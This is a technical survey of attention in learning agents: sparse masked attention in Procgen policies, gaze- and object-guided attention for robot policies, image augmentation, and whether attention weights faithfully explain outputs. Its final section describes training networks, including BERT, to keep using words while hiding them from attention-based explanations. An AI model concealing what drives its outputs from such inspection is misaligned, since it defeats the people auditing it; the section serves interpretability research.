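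In the earlier game example, the player's token gave 0.7 of its weight to the coin and 0.1 each to itself, the enemy and the wall. Closing the connections to the enemy and the wall raises the coin's weight to 0.875 and the player's to 0.125. The random 0 or 1 that closes or opens a connection has no useful gradient, so training uses the binary value in the forward pass and the gradient of a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

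### Counting open paths

Closing one connection does not necessarily remove an input, because information can take an indirect route through another token. Lei and colleagues therefore count all the open paths through the network. With $L$ layers, the table of path counts is

$$\bar A = (M^L + I)\cdots(M^2 + I)(M^1 + I)$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connections, which carry each token's own contents forward whatever the masks do.

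Take three tokens (player, coin and enemy, in that order) and two layers. In the first layer, the only open connection lets the coin's token read the enemy's. In the second, the only one lets the player's token read the coin's. The path counts are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of the result is for the player's token. Its last entry is 1 because information about the enemy reaches the player's token through the coin's token, although neither layer connects the two directly. If the player's token also attended to the enemy's token in the first layer, this entry would be 2.

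A policy must also combine the tokens into a single output vector, and this step has its own mask. If the output uses only the player's final token, the number of open paths is the sum of the first row, which is 3. If every connection were open, $n$ tokens and $L$ layers would give $n(n+1)^L$ paths, or 48 here, so the masks leave 6.25% of the paths open.

Horsch and colleagues add a loss that pulls this share towards a target $\alpha$:

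$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\alpha - \frac{\text{open paths}}{\text{maximum paths}}\Big)^2\right]$$

The main experiment uses a target of $\alpha = 0.05$. The example is slightly above this target, so the loss would push towards closing connections. If the example were below the target, the loss would push towards opening some.

A policy with 5% of its paths open can use much more than 5% of the screen. In the example, the output depends on all three inputs although only 6.25% of the paths are open. With 64 tokens and two layers, all 64 tokens could reach the output through 64 of the 270,400 possible paths. A network that meets the 5% target exactly would need to draw on at least 24 tokens, because $k$ tokens give at most $k(k+1)^2$ paths. (The paper also gives a version of the formula without the identity matrix in the first layer, which would leave out the residual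 path around that layer.) The count also ignores the attention weights, so a path with a weight of 0.001 counts as much as one with a weight of 0.9.

### Results on ten Procgen games

The agents were trained with PPO on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps, with ten seeds. The table compares ordinary and sparse attention and includes each agent's generalisation gap.

| Game | Training, ordinary | Training, sparse | Unseen, ordinary | Unseen, sparse | Gap, ordinary | Gap, sparse |
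|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 14.42 | 26.51 | 11.32 | 21.61 | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Chaser | 3.19 | 9.33 | 2.71 | 8.73 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Climber | 7.69 | 9.19 | 5.71 | 6.76 | 1.98 | 2.43 |
| Coinrun | 9.68 | 9.51 | 8.42 | 8.84 | 1.26 | 0.67 |
| Dodgeball | 5.33 | 13.24 | 3.85 | 10.95 | 1.48 | 2.29 |
| Fruitbot | 31.45 | 32.49 | 30.07 | 30.74 | 1.38 | 1.75 |
| Heist | 6.46 | 8.36 | 2.62 | 4.12 | 3.84 | 4.24 |
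| Leaper | 9.74 | 9.75 | 8.88 | 9.11 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Maze | 5.78 | 9.77 | 4.88 | 5.41 | 0.90 | 4.36 |
| Starpilot | 37.27 | 48.61 | 36.69 | 46.38 | 0.58 | 2.23 |

The sparse agent also did better than a purely convolutional agent on unseen levels in every game except coinrun, where the two were almost equal.

The generalisation gap grew in eight of the ten games. In dodgeball, the return on unseen levels nearly tripled, but the return on training levels rose by more. The ordinary agent's gap was small partly because it had learned little.

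One way to allow for this is to subtract the score an agent can get without seeing the game. Cobbe and colleagues measured that score by training policies with their observations blanked out, which scored 1.5 in dodgeball and 5 in maze. With this baseline subtracted, the ordinary dodgeball agent kept 61% of its training performance on unseen levels and the sparse agent kept 80%. By this measure, sparse attention improved both learning and generalisation in dodgeball.

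In maze, restricting attention seems to have helped the agent learn the training levels but not generalise. The ordinary agent barely beat the blank-screen score even on the training levels, while the sparse agent nearly reached the maximum of 10. On unseen mazes, both stayed close to the blank-screen score. The sparse agent had probably memorised most of its 200 mazes. The convolutional agent seems to have done the same, scoring 9.26 in training and 4.69 on unseen levels.

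Horsch and colleagues attribute the small improvement on unseen mazes to the agent's need to see nearly the whole maze, which leaves little to mask. This may be true, but the training scores show that the agent could still solve mazes with the mask. Agents trained on 200 levels can also score higher than 5.41. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) reports 8.33 on unseen mazes for a method based on exploration, against 5.78 for PPO, although those agents trained for 50 million steps.

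The comparison is cleaner in coinrun and leaper, where the ordinary and sparse agents did about equally well in training. On unseen levels, the sparse agents scored 0.42 higher in coinrun and 0.23 higher in leaper, and each difference was about twice its standard error. This is the best evidence in the experiment that sparse attention reduces overfitting, but the effect is small.

### Why the agents learned more

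Differences between seeds suggest that some of the gain came from more reliable training. In chaser, the standard deviation across the ten ordinary agents was about 4.6, larger than their mean training return of 3.19, so a few runs probably learned the game while most failed. The sparse agents had a mean of 9.33 and a standard deviation of about 1.1. All the agents used the same PPO settings, and Horsch and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the settings for each game could bring the ordinary agents closer.

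Irrelevant inputs can also slow learning directly. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, show this for a linear model that has to learn $y = mx + c$. The model also receives a distractor, a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with $y$. It predicts $w_0 + w_1x + w_2d$, where $d$ is the distractor, so $w_2$ should end at zero. If $e = w_0 - c$ is the error in the constant, the average update with learning rate $\eta$ is

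$$e \leftarrow e - \eta\Big(e + \frac{w_2}{2}\Big), \qquad w_2 \leftarrow w_2 - \eta\Big(\frac{e}{2} + \frac{w_2}{3}\Big)$$

The distractor averages ½, so its weight can partly replace the constant, and an error in one can partly cancel an error in the other. Without the distractor, the error in the constant shrinks by a fraction $\eta$ at each step. With it, the slowest combination of the two errors shrinks by a fraction of only about $0.066\,\eta$, roughly 15 times slower. More data would not help, because these updates are already calculated for an unlimited amount.

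Horsch and colleagues did not test other plausible explanations for the improvement in Procgen. For example, the masks are random, so they may act partly like attention dropout. Comparing their agent with one that closes the same number of connections at random would show how much the learned choice matters. Drawing new masks at each update would also distort PPO's probability ratio, as ordinary dropout does, unless most mask probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

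The masks may also prevent attention collapse. Ordinary attention can give one of 64 tokens 99% of its weight only if that token's logit is about 8.7 higher than all the others. A mask can exclude the other tokens even when all the logits are equal, so the logits need not grow as large. The paper does not report attention entropy, so it is unclear whether attention had collapsed in the ordinary agents.

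The team also tried a wide range of values for $\alpha$. In dodgeball, every level of sparsity they tried improved the return on unseen levels, and in maze none made much difference. There is no known way to choose the best value in advance. These results cover only unseen levels, so they do not separate better learning from better generalisation either.

### Masks on pixels and state variables

Adding a pixel mask to the ordinary attention agent raised its return on unseen levels in four of the ten games and lowered it in six. This fits the argument that pixel masks fail on new levels, but the result could have another cause.

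*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023) trains a three-layer convolutional network to produce a mask that dims irrelevant pixels. The network adds 0.2% to the agent's parameters and learns only from the critic's prediction error, which rises if the mask hides information needed for the prediction.

That error gives little reason to hide a background that never changes during training, so Grooten and colleagues also blended training images with random photographs. They trained agents on six simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds, then tested them with videos playing behind the robot. The table shows the average return over five seeds.

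| Training images | No mask | Pixel mask |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 175 | 183 |
| Half also blended with photographs | 481 | 664 |

Grooten and colleagues' mask made almost no difference without the photographs. Horsch and colleagues do not mention altering the training images in this way in their Procgen comparison, so their pixel mask may not have had the training images it needed to work. Backgrounds vary across the 200 training levels but stay the same within each level. Grooten and colleagues also used SAC and left PPO for later work.

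The method also worked on a real robot arm that had to move its camera towards a red dot on a screen. With videos playing behind the dot, the agent with a mask received a reward of 0.74 per step near the end of an episode, against 0.47 for the same agent without one. As in the earlier results, the mask also improved performance in training, with 1.95 against 1.18 on the plain training screen.

A simpler mask can be enough when the same inputs are always irrelevant. Senapati and Hanna added 40 irrelevant variables to agents' inputs, half of them random noise and half calculated from the agent's own actions. They multiplied each input by a learned number between 0 and 1 that did not depend on the current state. Across 12 control tasks, this closed much of the gap to agents that received only the relevant variables. It matched *MaDi*'s state-dependent mask with TD3 and outperformed it with SAC.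 Senapati and Hanna suggest that a mask that depends on the observation can itself overfit, which is similar to Horsch's argument. A fixed mask would not suit Procgen, though, because an enemy can appear anywhere on the screen.

### Sparse attention in world models

*SPARTAN* tests more directly whether sparse attention finds the right inputs, because Lei and colleagues knew which objects influenced which others in two simulated environments. Their model minimises the number of open paths only while its prediction error stays at or below that of a fully connected model. The policy version has no such limit on error and aims to keep a fixed share of paths open, whatever the task requires.

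In a version of Pong, *SPARTAN*'s map of influences differed from the true one by 1.5 connections on average. An ordinary transformer's map differed by 6.4, even with the attention threshold that made its map most accurate. The two models' prediction errors were almost the same, so the ordinary transformer predicted accurately without attending only to the real causes.

The team also removed vehicles that people had judged irrelevant from recordings of real traffic. This changed the ordinary transformer's prediction error by 33%, and *SPARTAN*'s by less than 22%. The same test would suit policies. If an agent ignores distant enemies, removing them from an unseen level should not change its actions. Horsch and colleagues instead compare attention maps for a few example screens. A later section discusses what such maps can show about an agent's reasons.

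Sparse attention may help most when data are scarce. In a TU Delft thesis, Ebersberger penalised attention weights in a world model for MiniGrid. The sparse model predicted held-out transitions more accurately and varied less between random initialisations, particularly with little data.

Restricting attention in time has had less success. De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, changed how UniZero, an agent that plans with a transformer world model, attends to its past. One version gave each head a learned memory window and blocked everything older. Another added a bell-shaped preference to the logit of a token $d$ positions back:

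$$-\frac{(d-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Each head learned its preferred distance $\mu$ and the width $\sigma$. The agents played 26 Atari games for 100,000 steps each, with five seeds. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, agents with ordinary attention averaged 0.13, those with memory windows 0.095 and those with the bell-shaped preference 0.23. Agents with both the windows and the preference averaged 0.00.

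The team concludes that smooth preferences work better than hard limits. The smooth version was also narrow, so the results are not evidence against narrow attention. It started with $\mu = 6$ and $\sigma = 1$, which puts about 99% of the weight on five neighbouring tokens if the tokens' scores are otherwise equal. A wider start, with $\sigma = 3$, did worse in all four games the team used to compare widths.

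A hard window may fail because a blocked token contributes nothing to the output, so training gets no signal that the token would have been useful. The random masks in Horsch's policies partly avoid this, because even an unlikely connection opens occasionally. De Dios Allegue and colleagues measured how quickly agents learned the games they were trained on, so their results do not show whether either version generalises better.

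### Spreading attention or narrowing it

These results seem to conflict with those of TQL, the critic whose training keeps attention spread out. The two methods differ in several ways.

| | TQL | Sparse masked attention |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Critic | Policy |
| Training data | Fixed recordings | The agent's own new experience |
| Inputs | State variables and actions | Regions of an image |
| Intended to prevent | Collapse of attention in large networks | Reliance on irrelevant inputs |
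| What training controls | Minimum entropy of the attention weights | Share of open paths |
| Tested on | The tasks in the recordings | Unseen levels |

Part of the conflict disappears because entropy and path counts measure different things. A token with fewer connections can still spread its attention more. For example, a token that can read only 4 of 64 tokens but weights them equally has an attention entropy of 1.39 nats, while a token that can read all 64 but gives 99.9% of its weight to one has an entropy of about 0.01 nats.

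A network could satisfy both constraints. Dong and colleagues begin their search for an entropy target at 80% of the maximum, which a token can reach by attending evenly to at least 28 of 64 tokens. If every token in a two-layer network did this, about 9% of the paths would be open, not far above Horsch's 5%. TQL also sets a lower target for the output layer, which calls for less even attention there, because this made training more stable.

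Another possible explanation is that an uncontrolled collapse harms learning while a trained mask does not. Saturated weights change little during training, whereas training with a random mask continues to sample other connections. The formulas make this explanation plausible, but neither team tested it. Dong and colleagues did not count paths, and Horsch and colleagues did not report entropy. Researchers could test it by training the same network with an entropy minimum, with sparse masks, with both and with neither, and recording entropy and the number of paths each time.

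The difference between critics and policies is probably not the whole explanation. Senapati and Hanna's mask worked about equally well whether it learned from the actor's loss or the critic's, and *MaDi*'s mask learns only from the critic's, so critics can also benefit from ignoring inputs. When Senapati and Hanna trained one mask on both losses, returns fell almost to zero. Kachaev and colleagues found much the same when gradients from both losses updated a shared transformer. Neither Dong's team nor Horsch's tried its method on the other kind of network.

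Sparse masks also improved training returns and, in several games, made the results more consistent between seeds, so narrowing attention may help stability as well as generalisation. TQL spreads attention, but its effect on generalisation remains untested.

The proportion of irrelevant inputs, which is low in TQL's tasks and high on many Procgen screens, may matter more. In Senapati and Hanna's experiments, useless variables slowed learning and a mask undid much of this effect. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because their networks had no attention layers. A more direct test would be to add useless variables to TQL's tasks. If the explanation is right, the benefit of spreading attention should shrink as more are added.

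## Does it help to teach a policy where to look?

Showing robot policies where people look has raised their success rates in imitation learning, but only when the guidance was weak. For agents that learn from rewards, researchers have mostly used guidance that needs no human, such as altered training images, and this has also helped on unfamiliar backgrounds.

Outside information about relevance could help to rule out misleading cues that a learned mask might keep.

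### A target for attention

The usual method adds a second loss, which compares the policy's attention weights over the image patches, $S$, with a target map $G$ whose entries also sum to 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,S), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,S) = \sum_j G_j \ln\frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two maps match. Suppose an image has four patches, and the target map gives 0.85 to the patch containing a cup and 0.05 to each of the others. If the policy gives every patch 0.25, the divergence is 0.80. Its slope with respect to the logit of patch $j$ is $S_j - G_j$, where $S_j$ is the policy's attention to that patch and $G_j$ is the target's. For the cup the slope is −0.60, so training raises the cup's logit.

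The strength $\lambda$ determines how easily the action loss can override the target. When training settles, the slopes of the two losses with respect to each logit cancel out. To hold the cup's weight 0.1 below its target, the action loss needs a slope of only 0.0001 if $\lambda$ is 0.001, but a slope of 1 if $\lambda$ is 10.

The formula also suggests that such a loss could correct a saturated head. If nearly all the weight is on the wrong patch, the slope for the cup is still about −0.85, whereas the action loss has a small slope because it passes through the softmax, which is nearly flat there.

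### Human gaze

Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, used an eye tracker to record where 20 people looked on a screen as they controlled a robot remotely. The screen showed the view from one of the robot's three cameras. The recordings cover 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. The policy sees all three views, so the team used software to estimate the matching gaze points in the other two. This worked for only 71% to 79% of targets in the wrist-camera views, and the software placed the remaining targets at the centre of the image.

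The team then trained π0.5 to imitate the demonstrations. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, a transformer that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They applied the gaze loss to one attention layer, and the trained policy does not need gaze data to run.

On 18 real-robot tasks with 100 trials each, gaze raised the average success rate from 48.1% to 58.6%, and every task improved. Success rose from 55.8% to 66.8% under familiar conditions and from 40.3% to 50.3% when the team moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractors. Gaze helped the policy learn the tasks, but there is little sign that it reduced overfitting, because the drop between the two conditions was about the same without gaze (15.5 points) as with it (16.5 points).

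Pani and colleagues varied the strength and the target on six of the tasks, again with imitation learning.

| Target map | Strength $\lambda$ | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.5% |
| Real gaze | 0.001 | 73.5% |
| Real gaze | 0.01 | 58.0% |
| Real gaze | 10 | 38.0% |
| Gaze predicted by a model | not stated | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | not stated | 55.5% |
| All patches equally | not stated | 49.5% |

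The useful range is narrow. A strength of 0.01 removed the whole gain, and 10 did serious harm. The team reported no strength below 0.001, so the best value could be lower than that.

Reshaping attention is not enough by itself, since the artificial central and even targets did worse than no target. The poor result with the even target also fits the earlier concern that spreading attention suits camera images badly. Because central targets hurt, the gain from gaze might grow if the software had to fall back on central targets less often.

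Predicted gaze gave more than half the benefit of real gaze without an eye tracker. However, the prediction model was built to estimate where people look, so this result does not show that human gaze is unnecessary. A stricter control would use real gaze maps from the wrong moments, which are just as concentrated but carry no information about the current scene.

The best penalty strength does not carry over to other methods. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) trained convolutional networks by imitation and penalised the squared difference between their activation maps and human gaze, with a strength of 10 for Atari games and 0.0001 for simulated driving. These values mean little without the sizes of the imitation loss and the gaze penalty they balance.

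### Labelled objects

A target can also come from object labels. *GuidedVLA* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to outline the object that the robot should handle, and people checked the outlines. The loss is $-\ln m$, where $m$ is the total attention on the object, so the policy can attend to any part of it. This loss applies only to selected heads in an added branch, and the remaining heads can attend elsewhere. The branch contributes nothing at first, which preserves the original policy's behaviour.

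These policies also learned by imitation. On LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with altered cameras, lighting and objects, the object heads raised success from 68.2% to 73.4%. But heads trained to recognise the current stage of the task, without any target for attention, reached 72.5%. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra training task or extra layers rather than from looking at the right object.

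### Altered images

Image augmentation changes a training image in ways that should not affect the right action, for example by blending it with a random photograph. This trains the network to ignore such changes without specifying where it should look.

Augmentation can destabilise Q-learning if the random changes also affect the bootstrapped targets. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, avoided this with a method called SVEA. It computes the target $y$ from unaltered images and trains the critic to predict it from both the clean image $s$ and an altered copy $\tilde{s}$:

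$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \tfrac12\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2 + \tfrac12\big(Q(\tilde{s},a)-y\big)^2$$

The shared target pushes the two estimates to agree. The policy trains only on clean images but uses the critic's image features, so it can benefit indirectly.

Hansen and colleagues tested SVEA on agents that learned from rewards to control a simulated robot arm. The table gives success rates in training and in environments with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions, averaged over five seeds. The baseline used only small random shifts of the image.

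| Network | Reach a mark | Follow a moving mark | Push a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, baseline | 100% / 60% | 100% / 69% | 76% / 26% |
| Convolutional, SVEA | 100% / 89% | 100% / 96% | 72% / 48% |
| Vision transformer, baseline | 93% / 14% | 100% / 16% | 73% / 5% |
| Vision transformer, SVEA | 98% / 71% | 100% / 81% | 82% / 17% |

The vision transformer, which attends over 144 image patches, overfitted far more than the convolutional network. SVEA greatly helped the transformer on two of the three tasks, but it still performed worse than the convolutional version in the new environments. On a simulated walking task with random colours, the transformer did better, with a return of 877 compared with 760 for the convolutional network.

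Augmentation may work partly by making the test scenes familiar, as *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation* (2024) argues about the photographs SVEA uses. In the paper's experiments, SVEA did worse under strong colour changes when it was trained from rewards with only mild colour changes instead of the photographs.

In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) tested augmentation on two vision-language-action models trained first by imitation and then on rewards with PPO. Altering only the critic's images raised π0.5's success on the visual changes in LIBERO-Plus from 73.9% to 81.7%. For the other model, GR00T N1.5, blending in photographs made no difference, but random shifts raised success from 66.0% to 76.0%. They trained each configuration only once, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

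Training collapsed in both models whenever the actor received altered images. The robot acted on clean images, so the altered ones distorted PPO's probability ratio, much as new dropout masks do. Grooten and Vanschoren suspect that PPO then clipped too many of the updates. They had frozen the image features, so the critic could improve the policy only through better advantage estimates.

### The agent's own saliency map

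A critic can also supply its own target. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how strongly each pixel affects the critic's value estimate. They keep the most influential pixels in a mask $M$ and add the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_C = \big(Q(s,a) - Q(s \odot M,\,a)\big)^2$$

This loss is small if the estimate barely changes when the other pixels are removed. The network also learns to predict the mask from an altered copy of the image, which encourages it to find the same pixels despite the changes.

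The agents learned five control tasks from rewards, training against plain backgrounds. In the hardest tests, where videos replaced the background and the ground, their average score was 748, against 468 for SVEA. Without the masking loss or mask prediction, the average was 126. Adding only the masking loss raised it to 362, adding only mask prediction raised it to 375, and adding both raised it to 747, so the two seem to reinforce each other.

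The mask contains no outside information about relevance, so if the critic relies on a misleading cue, the cue's pixels will be among the most influential and the masking loss will preserve them. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs reasonably good maps from the start. Blending photographs into the altered images may correct some errors by making the background a less reliable cue.

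Later papers on agents that learn from rewards report better results. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, found that saliency-guided networks stopped identifying the relevant regions when images were altered. They apply the masking loss to altered images too, and penalise differences between the policy's action probabilities for clean and altered images. They report an average improvement of 14% over earlier methods in the hardest video tests. *Focus On What Matters* (2024), which uses separate models for the task and the background, reports higher scores than saliency-guided networks in all ten of its video tests.

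### Hiding whole objects

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) introduces OREO, a method that stops a policy from relying too heavily on any single object, without identifying which object is relevant. A separate network assigns each image region one of 512 codes, and similar regions, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to share a code. During training, OREO drops each code with a probability of 0.5, hiding every region that shares it, whereas ordinary dropout would usually leave part of each object visible.

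The team trained policies by imitation on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, which makes causal confusion more likely. On a scale where a human scores 100%, OREO averaged 105.6%, compared with 73.2% for ordinary imitation and 79.0% for dropout. The median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the average gain.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues later compared OREO with their gaze method on 15 games, again using imitation. Each method improved on ordinary imitation by an average of 13% on normal screens. When the screen also displayed the previous action, the improvement was 27% with gaze and 11% with OREO, which is consistent with gaze helping most when the screen contains an obvious distraction. Combining the two methods gave improvements of 22% on normal screens and 29% with the previous action displayed.

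Newer work on robots also suggests that hiding inputs can help even when the choice is random. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* describes a transformer policy that learns by imitation which inputs are relevant. The policy succeeded in 88% of attempts in altered scenes, compared with 23% for the ordinary version. Choosing inputs at random worked about as well in two of three tests (91% and 82%, compared with 88% and 84% for the learned choice). The learned choice was clearly better only in the third test, where it succeeded in 82% of attempts, compared with 48% for the random choice.

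### Do people look at what the robot needs?

An expert's gaze does not always show what is relevant to the task. Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume that distractions do not affect where an expert looks, but they concede that this is not always true. People also notice things without looking straight at them, so a gaze map may leave out an obstacle that the robot has to avoid. Bertoin and colleagues raise a similar concern that their own maps reflect a human idea of how a visual policy should work.

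Pani's results fit this objection, because an incomplete target should do more harm when the policy has to match it closely. But a very strong gaze loss could also outweigh the action loss, even if the target is perfect. In Jia's imitation experiments, success rose from 61.3% to 74.6% as the guided heads' attention to the object increased from 25% to 100%. So a close match is not always harmful, perhaps because the other heads could still attend elsewhere. Applying the gaze loss to only a few heads, at several strengths, would test this.

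### Looking without using

A policy can also match the target map without using the information it attends to. The loss compares only attention weights, which depend on queries and keys. The cup's value vector may carry little useful information, or later layers may ignore the head's output. The action could still depend on the background through other heads or the residual connections.

A higher success rate does not show that a policy relies on the regions it was taught to attend to, since the extra loss used to teach it may have improved the network's features in some other way. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a set of diagnostic tests for vision-language-action models, therefore combines measures of where attention falls with knockout tests, which disable part of a model to see whether its behaviour changes.

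The masking loss of saliency-guided networks is less open to this objection, because it compares the critic's output with and without the pixels outside the salient region. Biswas and colleagues (2024) applied a related idea to gaze, training the network's features to change when the regions people looked at were blurred and to stay similar when everything else was. In Banayeeanzade's imitation experiments, this method improved Atari scores by only about 1%, but it was the second-best method for driving.

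To test directly whether a policy trained with a gaze loss uses what it looks at, researchers could cover the cup in some trials and an equally large patch of background in others. If it does, covering the cup should change its actions much more than covering the background.

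## Are attention weights faithful explanations of a network's output?

Attention weights are not reliable explanations by themselves. Inputs with high weights tend to matter more than others, but a network can depend heavily on an input with a tiny weight and hardly at all on one with a very high weight. Much of the evidence comes from a debate in 2019 and 2020 about networks that classify text. Most of those networks had one or two attention layers on top of a recurrent network, so later work on transformers is a better guide to attention-based policies.

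### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. The two are often confused. An attention map that highlights the coin in a game looks plausible because a human player would look there too, but it is faithful only if the coin's token influenced the agent's action. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

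Faithfulness comes in degrees, and a test of it must be one an explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work on explanation methods whose output stays the same when researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers. Such methods cannot be explaining anything the model has learned.

Researchers have mainly used three tests on attention:

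- Remove an input, or set its attention weight to zero, and measure how much the output changes.
- Keep the inputs but substitute different attention weights, and check whether the output changes.
- Calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each input, and check whether the inputs with large gradients also have high attention weights.

Removing inputs and computing gradients are both imperfect ways to test whether attention weights are faithful. Removing an input can produce an example unlike any in the training data, and a gradient measures only the effect of a very small change. *Order in the Court* (2021) found that explanation methods often disagree with one another, so a mismatch between attention and gradients does not by itself show which is wrong.

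### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, applied all three tests to text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main network used an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector $h_t$ can contain information about any other word. One attention layer averages these vectors with weights $\alpha_t$, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction:

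$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

"Attention is not Explanation" compared the rankings of words by attention and by gradient, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. Attention agreed similarly weakly with how much the output changed when each word was removed. When a simpler encoder that processes each word separately replaced the LSTM, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that much of the mismatch arises because the LSTM mixes information from different words before the attention layer.

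Substituting other attention weights often barely changed the network's output. In one negative film review, the trained weights emphasised the word "waste". A different set emphasised "was", but the prediction stayed at 0.01, where 0 means negative and 1 positive. For many texts, Jain and Wallace found weights that were almost as different from the originals as possible but changed the output by no more than 0.01. The clearest exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes. When a patient had the disease, a few words were decisive, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

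The experiment shows that a prediction does not depend on one unique pattern of attention, but the network may still use its attention weights. If every word's vector already encodes the review's sentiment, any weighted average of the vectors gives the same prediction. Many sets of weights can also produce the same output because the film reviews averaged 179 words, and 179 weights that sum to 1 have 178 degrees of freedom. Fixing a single output number removes only one. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights they substituted.

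### Erasing the inputs with the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They tested only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance to the output, regardless of how earlier layers had processed the words. In networks that predicted question topics and review ratings, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and recalculated the output.

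Erasing the item with the highest weight almost always changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random item. However, in 84% to 90% of cases, neither erasure changed the class predicted by the networks that used an LSTM-like encoder and attended over sentences.

Serrano and Smith erased items in descending order of attention weight until the predicted class changed. This took fewer erasures than a random order, but ranking the items by gradient usually took even fewer. In every network that mixed information between words before attention, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In networks without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

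The network often kept its decision after the items with the highest attention weights were erased, which undermines the common practice of presenting those few weights as the reason for a decision. This does not prove that the erased items were unimportant. If three sentences each identify a question as being about sport, erasing one leaves two that support the same answer. The gradient ranking also had an advantage, because it used the slope of the same decision that the erasures were meant to change.

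### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with gradients convincing but objected to their substituted weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text, without requiring a trained attention layer to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation without providing the only one.

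They first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On two news datasets, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Substituting weights on these tasks therefore reveals little about whether attention explains the output. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained the network from eight random seeds and found that attention on the negative diabetes cases varied widely between seeds, so finding very different weights there is less surprising.

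Next they trained a complete network, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. On film reviews, the adversary reached an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original, although its attention diverged from the original's by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.693.

To test whether the two sets of weights were equally informative, they imposed each on a simple network that processes every word separately. The table shows that network's F1 scores.

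| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best or nearly the best guide on all four tasks, so they do identify useful words, while the adversary's weights were much worse on three. But a word can be useful to another network even if the original network did not rely on it. The adversary also supports part of Jain and Wallace's case, because it is a real trained network that classifies film reviews accurately even though its attention is a poor guide to the useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation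 or a faithful one, and they advise caution about treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

### Networks trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to keep using certain words while giving them almost no attention. They chose tasks that were difficult without those words and added a penalty to the usual loss:

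$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} - \lambda \ln\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in I}\alpha_j\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the set of words to hide. The penalty is $2.3\lambda$ if those words receive 90% of the attention and $0.01\lambda$ if they receive 1%.

One of the networks was BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. In a task where pronouns determined the correct label, it was 100% accurate with the pronouns and 72.8% without them. The penalty cut the largest share of attention any head gave to the pronouns from 99.7% to less than 0.001%, but accuracy was still 99.9%, so the network must still have been using the pronouns.

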